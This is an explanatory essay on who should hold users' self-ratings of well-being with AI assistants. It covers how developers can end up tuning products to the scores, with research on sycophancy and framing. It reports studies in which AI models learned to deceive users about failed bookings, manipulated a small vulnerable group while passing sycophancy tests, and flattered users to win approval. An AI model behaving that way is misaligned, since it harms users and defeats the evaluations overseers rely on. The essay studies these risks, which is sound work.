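# Who should hold users' self-ratings of life with an AI assistant: the developer, an independent body or a data trust

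## What is being held, and what does holding it involve?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries on conversations in ordinary language. Some people use one for months and bring it personal matters, such as a quarrel with a sister, a job they are thinking of leaving, or trouble sleeping. The developer, the company that makes and runs the assistant, can see what these people type but knows much less about how their lives are going. One way to find out is to ask them. A self-rating is a person's own answer to a fixed question about their state, such as "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?" Similar questions can cover mood, goals, relationships or reliance on the assistant.

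Custody means control over the whole process of asking those questions: choosing whom to ask, sending the questions out, keeping and analysing the answers, and publishing the result. A custodian is an organisation that has all or part of that control. The developer is the obvious candidate because it already has the users' addresses, but the answers may make its own product look good or bad.

### Why ask outside the assistant

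Asking users for self-ratings in the chat window would cost the least, but an assistant that talks with someone for months can change how that person describes their life without saying anything false. The philosophical essay *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives the example of a user who describes an uncomfortable conversation at work. Claude replies that the user was brave, which gives the user an interpretation they might not have reached alone. A reply that focused on the colleague's hurt feelings could have been just as true.

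Which truths a person hears can affect what they come to believe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulation of a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to affirm whatever the user already believes. When the researchers restricted the bot to true statements, fewer simulated users spiralled into false beliefs, but some still did because the bot could select truths that suited the belief. No real people took part, so the result shows only that this is possible, not how common it is. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related pattern among people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. That study could not establish cause.

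*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each saw a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned a given topic saw the same twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. About four in five participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated the practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

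Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read the benefit version gave ratings 0.375 points more favourable, and those who read the harm version gave ratings 0.398 points less favourable. These effects are small by the usual conventions, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the spread of individual answers) of 0.25 and 0.27. The summaries only repeated information that the comparison group could read further down the page, and the groups spent similar amounts of time reading, so emphasis most likely explains the differences. Harm summaries also shifted what people said they intended to do and which policies they supported. Benefit summaries did not reliably shift either, but they had more influence on the attitudes of people who trusted AI more, which is a problem if months of use build trust.

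The exposure lasted minutes and the questions followed immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift would have lasted a week. Some of the material also contained factual errors, which makes it an imperfect test of how true but selective statements can shift opinion. Most people are also probably less firm in their opinions of raw milk than in their opinions of their own marriages.

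Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closer to studying long use. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, with which they were to discuss personal dilemmas twelve times over three weeks, or to no chatbot. Users of the affirming version reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). The time they spent with other people did not measurably differ. The affirming chatbot seems to have changed users' standard of comparison. They felt almost as well understood by it as by the people around them, and that narrower gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction.

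It is hard to tell whether this is a framing effect, meaning a change in people's answers that comes from how the assistant presents things, with no matching change in their state. The unchanged hours suggest that it is, but hours are a limited measure of a friendship, and the conversations themselves may have got worse. The finding is also tentative, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, the researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, and general emotional well-being did not differ between the groups. Still, a developer would want to know about the change, and users had little reason to mention it in the chat.

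### What makes a self-rating unassisted

An unassisted self-rating is one that a person gives without the AI assistant asking, rewording, explaining or seeing the question at the time. In a standard account of how people answer surveys, which Tourangeau and colleagues proposed in 2000 and *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises, a respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment and fits that judgment to the scale. The definition excludes the assistant because it could influence any of these steps. It could explain what "satisfied" means, bring up last week's good news, remark on how far the user has come, or suggest that this sounds like an 8.

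Removing the assistant from the questionnaire keeps it from adjusting an answer while the user gives it, but doesn't undo its influence over the preceding months. A user who has come to see a tedious job as a stepping stone, with some encouragement from the assistant, will recall and judge the job in that light on a plain web form too. Unassisted ratings therefore should not be presented as free of the assistant's influence.

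Unlike a self-rating of life with an assistant, a thumbs-up records whether one reply pleased one person at one moment. Developers already use these clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how the company compared candidate models partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, and how an April 2025 update added those clicks to the training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this, together with other changes, may have helped make the model sycophantic. Such clicks can be a poor guide to how people fare. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants rated the affirming chats as more helpful than the neutral ones, yet the same participants grew less satisfied with their social lives. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long study, found that an AI built to seek a relationship with its users lifted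 their mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than an AI built to avoid one. The lift shrank from session to session, and psychosocial health did not improve.

Surveys that the assistant conducts lie somewhere in between. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an interviewer that Anthropic built on Claude asked Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025 how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. It then passed the results to human researchers. The method has merits. It can follow up an interesting remark in any of 70 languages, which a 0-to-10 scale cannot do, and Anthropic tells participants beforehand how it plans to use their responses. But the questions come from the product that people are being asked about, and each follow-up question steers the answer a little.

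The ratings would stay with the company even if they were unassisted. Anthropic stores the interviews and uses the responses for research, for improving its models and services, and for publication. If it replaced the AI interviewer with a fixed question sent by e-mail and answered on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratings would fully meet the definition of unassisted, but the company would still draw up the mailing list, run the web form, own the database, calculate the results and decide whether anyone else saw them.

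### Five jobs, and how each can go wrong

An invented example shows how much room that leaves. A monthly panel of users rates life satisfaction from 0 to 10, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the mean) of 2. Each version of the assistant gets 1,000 answers, all from different people. Chance alone makes the averages of two equally good versions differ a little. The standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.09, so a gap needs to exceed roughly 0.18 of a point to pass the usual 95% test. An effect as large as the one on social satisfaction (d = 0.20) would be 0.4 of a point here and clearly detectable. A distortion of about 0.2 of a point would also be detectable, but it would look the same as an improvement in the product.

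Custody of this panel consists of five jobs.

The custodian first chooses respondents from a sampling frame, a list of users, and whoever writes the list can leave out people who are likely to give low ratings. If one in five of those who tried a new version have given it up, and they rate their lives 6.2 on average while those who stayed average 7.2, a frame that includes everyone yields 7.0. A frame of currently active accounts yields 7.2, so the new version appears to have improved people's lives because it drove the unhappier users away. This can happen without anyone intending it, since active accounts are the natural list for a company to pull.

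Hosting the questions means running the form on which people answer and controlling its wording, order and layout. Earlier questions influence the answers to later ones (Schuman and Presser, 1981, cited in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026), and the wording at the ends of a scale also matters (Krosnick and Presser, 2010). A host could therefore ask only users of the new version what the assistant has helped them with this month before asking how satisfied they are with life. The comparison between versions would then be unfair, even if the life-satisfaction question was worded identically for both, though nobody can say without a test how far the scores would rise.

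Whoever stores the answers can delete or alter them. If answers follow a bell curve, the lowest 50 of the 1,000 average about 3, and removing them lifts the mean from 7.0 to 7.2. A custodian could describe the deletion as removing careless responses, which may be partly true. The danger is greatest under exclusive control, because no one else has a copy that would reveal the change.

Analysis can mislead more subtly, because each step can be defensible. Suppose a new version makes no difference, and an analyst divides respondents into twenty separate groups by age, country and length of use, then compares the versions within each group. There is about a 40% chance that at least one group will show a statistically significant improvement. The analyst could report only that group without falsifying anything.

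The remaining task is publishing, and the simplest way to distort the record is to publish only good news. If twelve new versions in a row have no effect, around six will still score higher than their predecessor by chance, with an average gain of 0.07 of a point. Publishing only those six would give the appearance of steady, modest progress. A custodian can also publish nothing. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that earlier worked on the harms of social media, believes that AI companies almost certainly track user welfare internally, and complains that they do not release their data or detailed methods. Its belief that they track welfare is an inference, since outsiders cannot see what the companies track. The question would be easier to settle if someone other than the companies were responsible for publishing.

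### Three candidates

The developer could do all five jobs itself. It has the technical means and the users, but it also has an incentive to tune the product to the scores. An independent research body, such as a university institute or a survey organisation with no stake in the product's sales, could run the panel as it would any other study. A data trust could hold the answers, and its independent trustees would manage them under a duty to the users who gave them.

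The three options can be combined by giving the five jobs to different organisations. The research body might write the form and analyse the answers, the trust might store them and decide who gets a copy, and the developer might supply only the list of users. The developer could not then delete 50 low scores, because it would never hold the database. If the trust deleted them, the research body might still have a copy. But more organisations would handle people's answers about their moods and marriages, and each transfer would be another chance for a leak.

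One job is hard to take away from the developer under any arrangement, because only the developer's records show who uses the assistant, who has stopped, and which version each person had. If an outside custodian receives a list of active accounts and mistakes it for a list of all users, including those who stopped, it will get 7.2 when the true figure is 7.0, however carefully it does the other four jobs.

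## Why would a developer tune its product to the scores?

A developer can raise its users' self-ratings by changing the assistant, even if the survey stays the same. Higher averages would help it answer critics and win customers, and many of its staff presumably want users' lives to go well. But ratings can rise because users' lives have improved or because the assistant describes their lives more favorably to them, and the staff who choose between versions may be unable to tell which has happened.

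### Three routes from score to product

The most direct way to tune an assistant to the scores is through training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A monthly rating of someone's whole life isn't a rating of any single answer, so the developer would first need linkage, which means joining a person's self-ratings to records of how they used the assistant. It could then train a second model to predict from a conversation how the user will later rate their life, and use those predictions as the reward.

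Meta has tuned a chatbot to a much simpler signal, the heart emoji that people can attach to its replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a little weight and by 28% with more. The versions trained for hearts had a bubblier tone, and with too much optimisation the model began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The versions trained for hearts also did worse on Meta's automatic scores for helpfulness and safety.

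A developer can also use the ratings without training on them, by building several candidate versions, trying each on some users and releasing the one with the highest average rating. This requires no linkage, only the average rating for each version (version-level scores).

Staff targets affect the product less directly. If a team's goal for the year is to raise average life satisfaction by 0.2, its members have a reason to try anything that might raise it, such as changing the assistant's tone or how often it reminds people of good news. The nearest documented case concerns usage rather than ratings. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some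 ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had written in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got done what they came for, though it also tracked whether they came back.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower remark in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized the new version, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

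Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, since people can chase a measure and still get some of what they wanted. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which a measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers.

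With self-ratings, the goal is how people's lives are going, and the discrepancy is everything else that moves their answers. Suppose a user sleeps badly and rates their life 6. A new version of the assistant gives better advice about sleep, the user starts sleeping through the night, and the next month they answer 7. Now suppose the new version gives no better advice but often ends a conversation by listing what went well that day. The user still sleeps badly but also answers 7, because of a framing effect. In both cases the user answers sincerely and without assistance.

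Training can also go wrong if the model that predicts ratings relies on something that merely accompanies a good rating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the developer then gets longer answers that are no better. Similarly, contented people may write cheerful messages and receive cheerful replies, so the predictor could learn to associate cheerful replies with high ratings. Training for cheerful replies would then raise the predicted ratings, whether or not anyone became more content.

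### Ten equally good versions

The invented panel shows how far wrong a developer can go in choosing among versions, even when nobody cheats. Suppose the developer builds ten versions that are equally good for users and collects 1,000 answers on each. The versions differ in how favourably they lead people to see their lives, and these framing effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Each version's average also has a sampling error of 2/√1,000, or about 0.063 points. The averages therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.063²), or about 0.21 points.

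The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring version should look about 1.54 × 0.21 = 0.32 points better than average. The two causes contribute to that gain in proportion to their variances, 0.04 for framing and 0.004 for sampling. About 0.03 points are sampling luck and disappear in a fresh sample. The other 0.29 persist because the winning version will keep presenting people's lives favorably.

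An independent body that repeated the survey with 1,000 new people would therefore remove the small part of the gain that came from luck, but confirm the large part that came from choosing a flattering version. A bigger panel doesn't help either. With 10,000 answers per version, luck adds almost nothing, but the developer identifies the most flattering version slightly more reliably, and the lasting gain is 0.31.

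The figure of 0.2 is an assumption. It is a tenth of the spread of individual answers, modest compared with the quarter that Xu and colleagues measured minutes after people read a one-sided summary, but nobody knows how much real versions of an assistant differ in this way months later. If the true figure were 0.05, the winning version would look only 0.12 better, and a repeat survey would remove well over half of that. Repeating the survey is therefore useful when framing effects are small. When they are larger than the sampling error, who runs the survey matters less than who sees each version's scores before deciding what to release.

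### What happened when companies optimised for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the training route with simulated users. They started with a small open model that had ordinary safety training and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, a booking service's tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the retrained model stopped lying but still talked users out of their trips.

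Their most relevant result for a panel comes from a therapy-like setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, encouraged them, and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. In a panel of 1,000, if the ratings of those 2%, or 20 people, each fell by three points, the average would fall by 0.06, a third of the 0.18 needed to tell two versions apart. No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the feedback rules so that gaming them would be rewarded, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often it does.

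User ratings influenced both the training and the release of OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI believes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users' ratings over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

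There is also evidence that ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A developer that never trained on ratings could still build a sycophantic model. The finding is less relevant to choosing among versions, because a developer with ten versions that already vary in flattery can pick the most flattering one without further training.

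*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations to examine whether users would reward such a version. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the data came from the company's own assistant, Claude. The main analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, which a Claude model sorted by their potential for "disempowerment", meaning leading people towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

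The researchers then ran the same classification on more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when the text suggested that people had already acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgments, often with signs of regret. It was still above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

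This gives some support to asking people later and about their lives, since regret takes time. It also suggests a limit, because someone who is happily mistaken may give a high rating however late they are asked. The comparison is observational, and people who press the buttons are not typical users. The apparent preference also did not pass straight into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, and selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

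### When an outside body runs the ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site, which no AI developer runs, turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data collected from the site to count 27 private variants that Meta was testing before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the one it preferred. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

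"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of how much a developer can gain from a second entry on Arena's leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The first gap is within the margin of error, as Arena pointed out in its reply, so it mostly shows how much a developer could gain by luck. The paper's simulated gains are less useful, because it gives them as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread.

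Arena estimates that picking the best of 50 variants adds around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades to nothing as new people vote. It argued that any sizeable, lasting boost has to come from a substantially better model. The estimate matches the 0.03 in the example. The argument has some force for a site that measures which answers people prefer, because a model that new voters keep preferring is better in that sense. It doesn't apply to life satisfaction, because the 0.29 would also last even though nobody's life had improved.

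Gains from training on Arena data can be narrow. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without any, but improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human votes.

The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response had skipped the issue that interested him most, which was that testing unpublished variants gives companies an incentive to game the ranking. The practice continues openly under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which let developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. A score stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after release. This helps correct for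 scores that were high by luck, but the developer still sees every variant's score before choosing which to release.

### The case for letting the developer see

A developer that cannot see the scores cannot use them to fix harm. OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic update on a Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update. A company without access to its users' reactions would have taken longer.

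That episode supports the argument less than it appears to, because OpenAI relied on signals it would still have if someone else ran a monthly panel, and the panel might not have sent out any questions in those four days. The argument is stronger for slow harm. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues found lower social satisfaction after three weeks among people who had rated the affirming chatbot as more helpful. A developer barred from seeing self-ratings would still tune its product, probably to thumbs ratings and return visits, and this finding suggests it might tune in the wrong direction.

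How much good the scores could do depends on how much the versions really differ in their effects on life satisfaction. The example assumed they don't. If these true effects also vary, independently of framing, the highest-scoring version's apparent gain splits as follows.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Apparent gain | Luck | Framing | Real improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0 |
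| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the developer should be allowed to choose by score, because users would be worse off if it weren't. In the second row, choosing by score helps users a little and the developer's publicity a lot. Nobody knows which row describes a real assistant, and we can't work it out from the scores alone. The last row seems unlikely to hold for most users, because many things besides software affect their lives.

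### Delayed, coarse and held-back scores

A custodian could give the developer some of this information while making it harder to select on framing. There seem to be no published tests of such arrangements for self-ratings, so what follows is based on the invented panel and similar cases.

Under delayed release, the developer gets the version-level scores only after it has chosen a version and replaced it with another, so it can't use them to pick the highest-scoring of the ten. It can still learn what kind of version scores well. Han and colleagues checked their heart predictor against ten past versions of Meta's chatbot that nobody had trained for hearts, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. If a developer could predict framing effects with a correlation of even 0.5, choosing among ten new versions by prediction would gain it about 0.15 of a point.

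Life satisfaction should be much harder to predict than hearts. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are difficult to model, and ten averages provide little data compared with a million labelled messages. Delay therefore protects best against tuning if the developer gets only averages, not individual answers it could link to conversations. But delay may also leave users with a harmful version for longer. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so waiting for the next one would have taken roughly ten weeks.

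Coarse release means reporting less detail, and its effect depends heavily on the form it takes. Rounding each average to the nearest half point leaves most of the developer's gain in place. In the example, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the ten equally good versions would round up to 7.5, and a developer that picked such a version whenever one appeared would still get about 0.23 of the 0.29. An alarm works better. If the custodian tells the developer only when a version scores more than 0.4 below the usual average, and the developer drops that version and chooses among the rest without further information, its expected gain from framing is about 0.01.

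The alarm would catch a version that really lowered life satisfaction by 0.6 about five times in six, and one that lowered it by 0.4 only half the time. It would also go off falsely in about a quarter of such batches of ten. A version that harms people while presenting their lives favorably may never score low enough to set it off.

The custodian could also give the developer the life-satisfaction scores but withhold the answers to a second question, such as how the respondent gets on with the people close to them. If the developer has selected for framing that affects only the first question, scores on the second will lag behind. Suppose half the variance in framing effects is common to both questions. The winning version would then gain 0.29 from framing on the released question and about 0.15 on the withheld one. If the same 1,000 people answer both questions and their answers have a correlation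 of 0.5, a 0.15 departure from the usual gap between the two scores is large enough to detect.

If scores rise on a question the developer knows about but not on one held back from it, that is a reason to investigate rather than proof of tuning, because a new version could really help people with their work and do nothing for their marriages. If the assistant makes people feel better about everything, scores on both questions rise and the check detects nothing. Held-back questions also become less useful over time. The number of established questions about well-being is limited, the developer can guess the likely ones, and any of its users may be on the panel and able to tell it what they were asked.

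Alerting the developer immediately to a large fall in scores and delaying release of the full averages would probably serve users better than either measure alone, with a hidden question as an occasional check. The averages would arrive too late for the developer to use them to choose product changes. The delay only works if someone else holds the answers, because a developer that stores them on its own servers can calculate the averages at any time.

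## What happens when the company holds the self-reports?

A developer that ran the monthly panel itself would do some of the work better than anyone else could. It can sample from its full list of users and link their answers to usage records without sending either to another organisation. It can also act quickly on bad news, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. The developer already stores users' conversations, which usually reveal more than a number from 0 to 10, so keeping the ratings on the same secured systems adds little to what a thief could steal.

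Usage logs help most when the group being studied is rare. Suppose 1% of users talk to the assistant for hours every day. A random panel of 1,000 users would include about ten of them, so the estimate of their average life satisfaction would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. A developer could pick out 1,000 such people from its logs and cut that margin to 0.12. If they were one point less satisfied than everyone else, the developer could clearly detect the difference, but a researcher using the random panel would probably miss it.

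### OpenAI's survey of its own users

OpenAI did something close to this in November 2024, when it showed a pop-up survey to two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets them talk to the assistant aloud. One group was a random sample, and the other was "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Ten of the eleven questions asked people how far they agreed with a statement, such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", and the last asked whether their desire to interact with other people had changed. The pop-up was a fixed form, so the assistant did not help people answer, although they answered inside the product they were judging.

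OpenAI linked the answers to internal user identifiers and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of loneliness, dependence or affection. No human read the conversations, and the study stored only the classifiers' labels. Most power users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a few triggered it in more than half their conversations. People who called ChatGPT a friend also tended to have more emotional conversations. Only a developer could have run this analysis on ordinary use at that scale.

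The survey also shows how much a developer may still not know. OpenAI did not collect data on users' gender or earlier experience with AI. The pop-up appeared only on the website, although the voice mode was at first available only on phones. People also chose whether to answer. The comparison between answers and conversations covered only about 400 people, because it required a completed survey and conversations mostly in English.

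Outsiders can check part of this work because Phang and colleagues released the instructions they gave the classifiers. Anyone with other conversations can sort them the same way, but the instructions don't let anyone recount the 4,076 answers. A small discrepancy in the published figures shows why recounting is useful. The researchers describe about 36 million classifications of some 3 million conversations, while OpenAI's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives a figure of nearly 40 million "interactions". The summary probably counts each classification as an interaction, which makes the study sound larger than it was.

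### The four-week trial with MIT

OpenAI also worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial. The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults through an online recruitment service and offered $100 to anyone who finished. They gave each participant a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, each combining one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with one kind of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice).

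*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) analysed data from the 981 people who completed the trial. The study used established questionnaires to measure four outcomes, two of them about the chatbot itself. The table gives the average at the first measurement and two of the main results, in points on each scale.

| Outcome and questionnaire | Scale | First average | One standard deviation more daily use | Engaging voice compared with text |
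| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness (UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items) | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Contact with family and friends (Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items) | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (part of the Affective Dependence Scale) | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale) | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

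These differences are small. The largest link with daily use, 0.10 on dependence, is about a seventh of the spread between participants on that scale. The chatbot may not have caused this link, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and those who were already becoming dependent may have talked longer. The comparison between voice and text is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants to voice or text at random. But the advantages of voice faded with longer use, and people who talked a lot to the neutral voice had less contact with others than people who typed as much.

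Across all the groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused these changes, since it had no group without a chatbot and the season might explain both. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to it for hours. More than 60% of those enrolled dropped out or failed to meet the researchers' conditions, which included not skipping the daily task three days in a row. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results over-represent those who liked it.

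Custody was more divided than in the pop-up survey. Participants answered through Qualtrics, a commercial survey service, rather than in ChatGPT. OpenAI supplied the accounts, and its staff removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. According to the joint summary, the MIT team ran the trial, but four of the resulting paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The two organisations obtained ethical approval together and registered their questions in advance, which made it harder to drop an inconvenient outcome later.

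OpenAI and MIT jointly published findings that heavier use went with more loneliness and dependence, so a developer that holds the data will sometimes publish unwelcome results. But joint authorship doesn't show whether MIT could have published if OpenAI had objected, and a project that relies on OpenAI's accounts and conversation records can't be repeated for the next version unless OpenAI agrees. Anthropic's interviews with its users likewise depend on Anthropic's decisions.

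### The study that Meta stopped

Social media companies have a longer record of handling such findings. In 2020, scientists at Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury. According to internal documents cited in a lawsuit by American school districts, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' allegation that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the results, and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them.

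The districts also allege that staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee reportedly compared staying silent to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about cigarettes. According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

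Meta denies suppressing the study. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot for a larger project and showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Legal Reader also quotes him as saying that Meta had designed the study to overcome such expectation effects and stopped it because the design had failed. He also accused the plaintiffs of choosing quotations to mislead.

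Stone's objection is serious. People know when they have left Facebook, and someone who expects to feel better may report feeling better whatever happens. Moving the answers to another custodian would let others judge whether this problem was bad enough to justify stopping the study, though it wouldn't solve the problem. If Meta had filed a plan beforehand to end the study if expectation effects persisted, and someone else had kept the plan and the answers, Stone could point to them. Instead, the findings became public about five years later because a court case forced Meta to hand over documents.

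According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, most of those documents were still not public in July 2026, Meta was contesting how much the court should unseal, and no trial had yet tested the claims. A related case brought by four states was due to open that August, and Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* that it had begun. The allegations about Mercury are still one side's reading of documents that few people have seen in full.

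Meta ran Mercury with Nielsen, an established survey firm. According to the plaintiffs, Nielsen's involvement didn't prevent Meta from ending the work and keeping the results. A developer could likewise hire a respected firm to send out the monthly question and still control publication.

### Independence by permission

In the same year as Mercury, Meta invited outside academics to take part in a separate study of how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes around the 2020 American election. Some of the experiments had people leave the platforms for a time or see posts in chronological order rather than ranked by Meta's algorithm. The academics took no money from Meta and insisted from the start that they would publish whatever they found, without interference from the company, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand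 How Facebook and Instagram*.

When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Clegg (2023) wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the outsiders had "full operational and intellectual independence". He said Meta had no authority to restrict their findings and planned to place de-identified data in an archive at the University of Michigan, where other researchers could check the results. These are stronger commitments than a company makes when it simply surveys its own users.

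The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and interviewed 41 people. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded in *Science* that they should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission".

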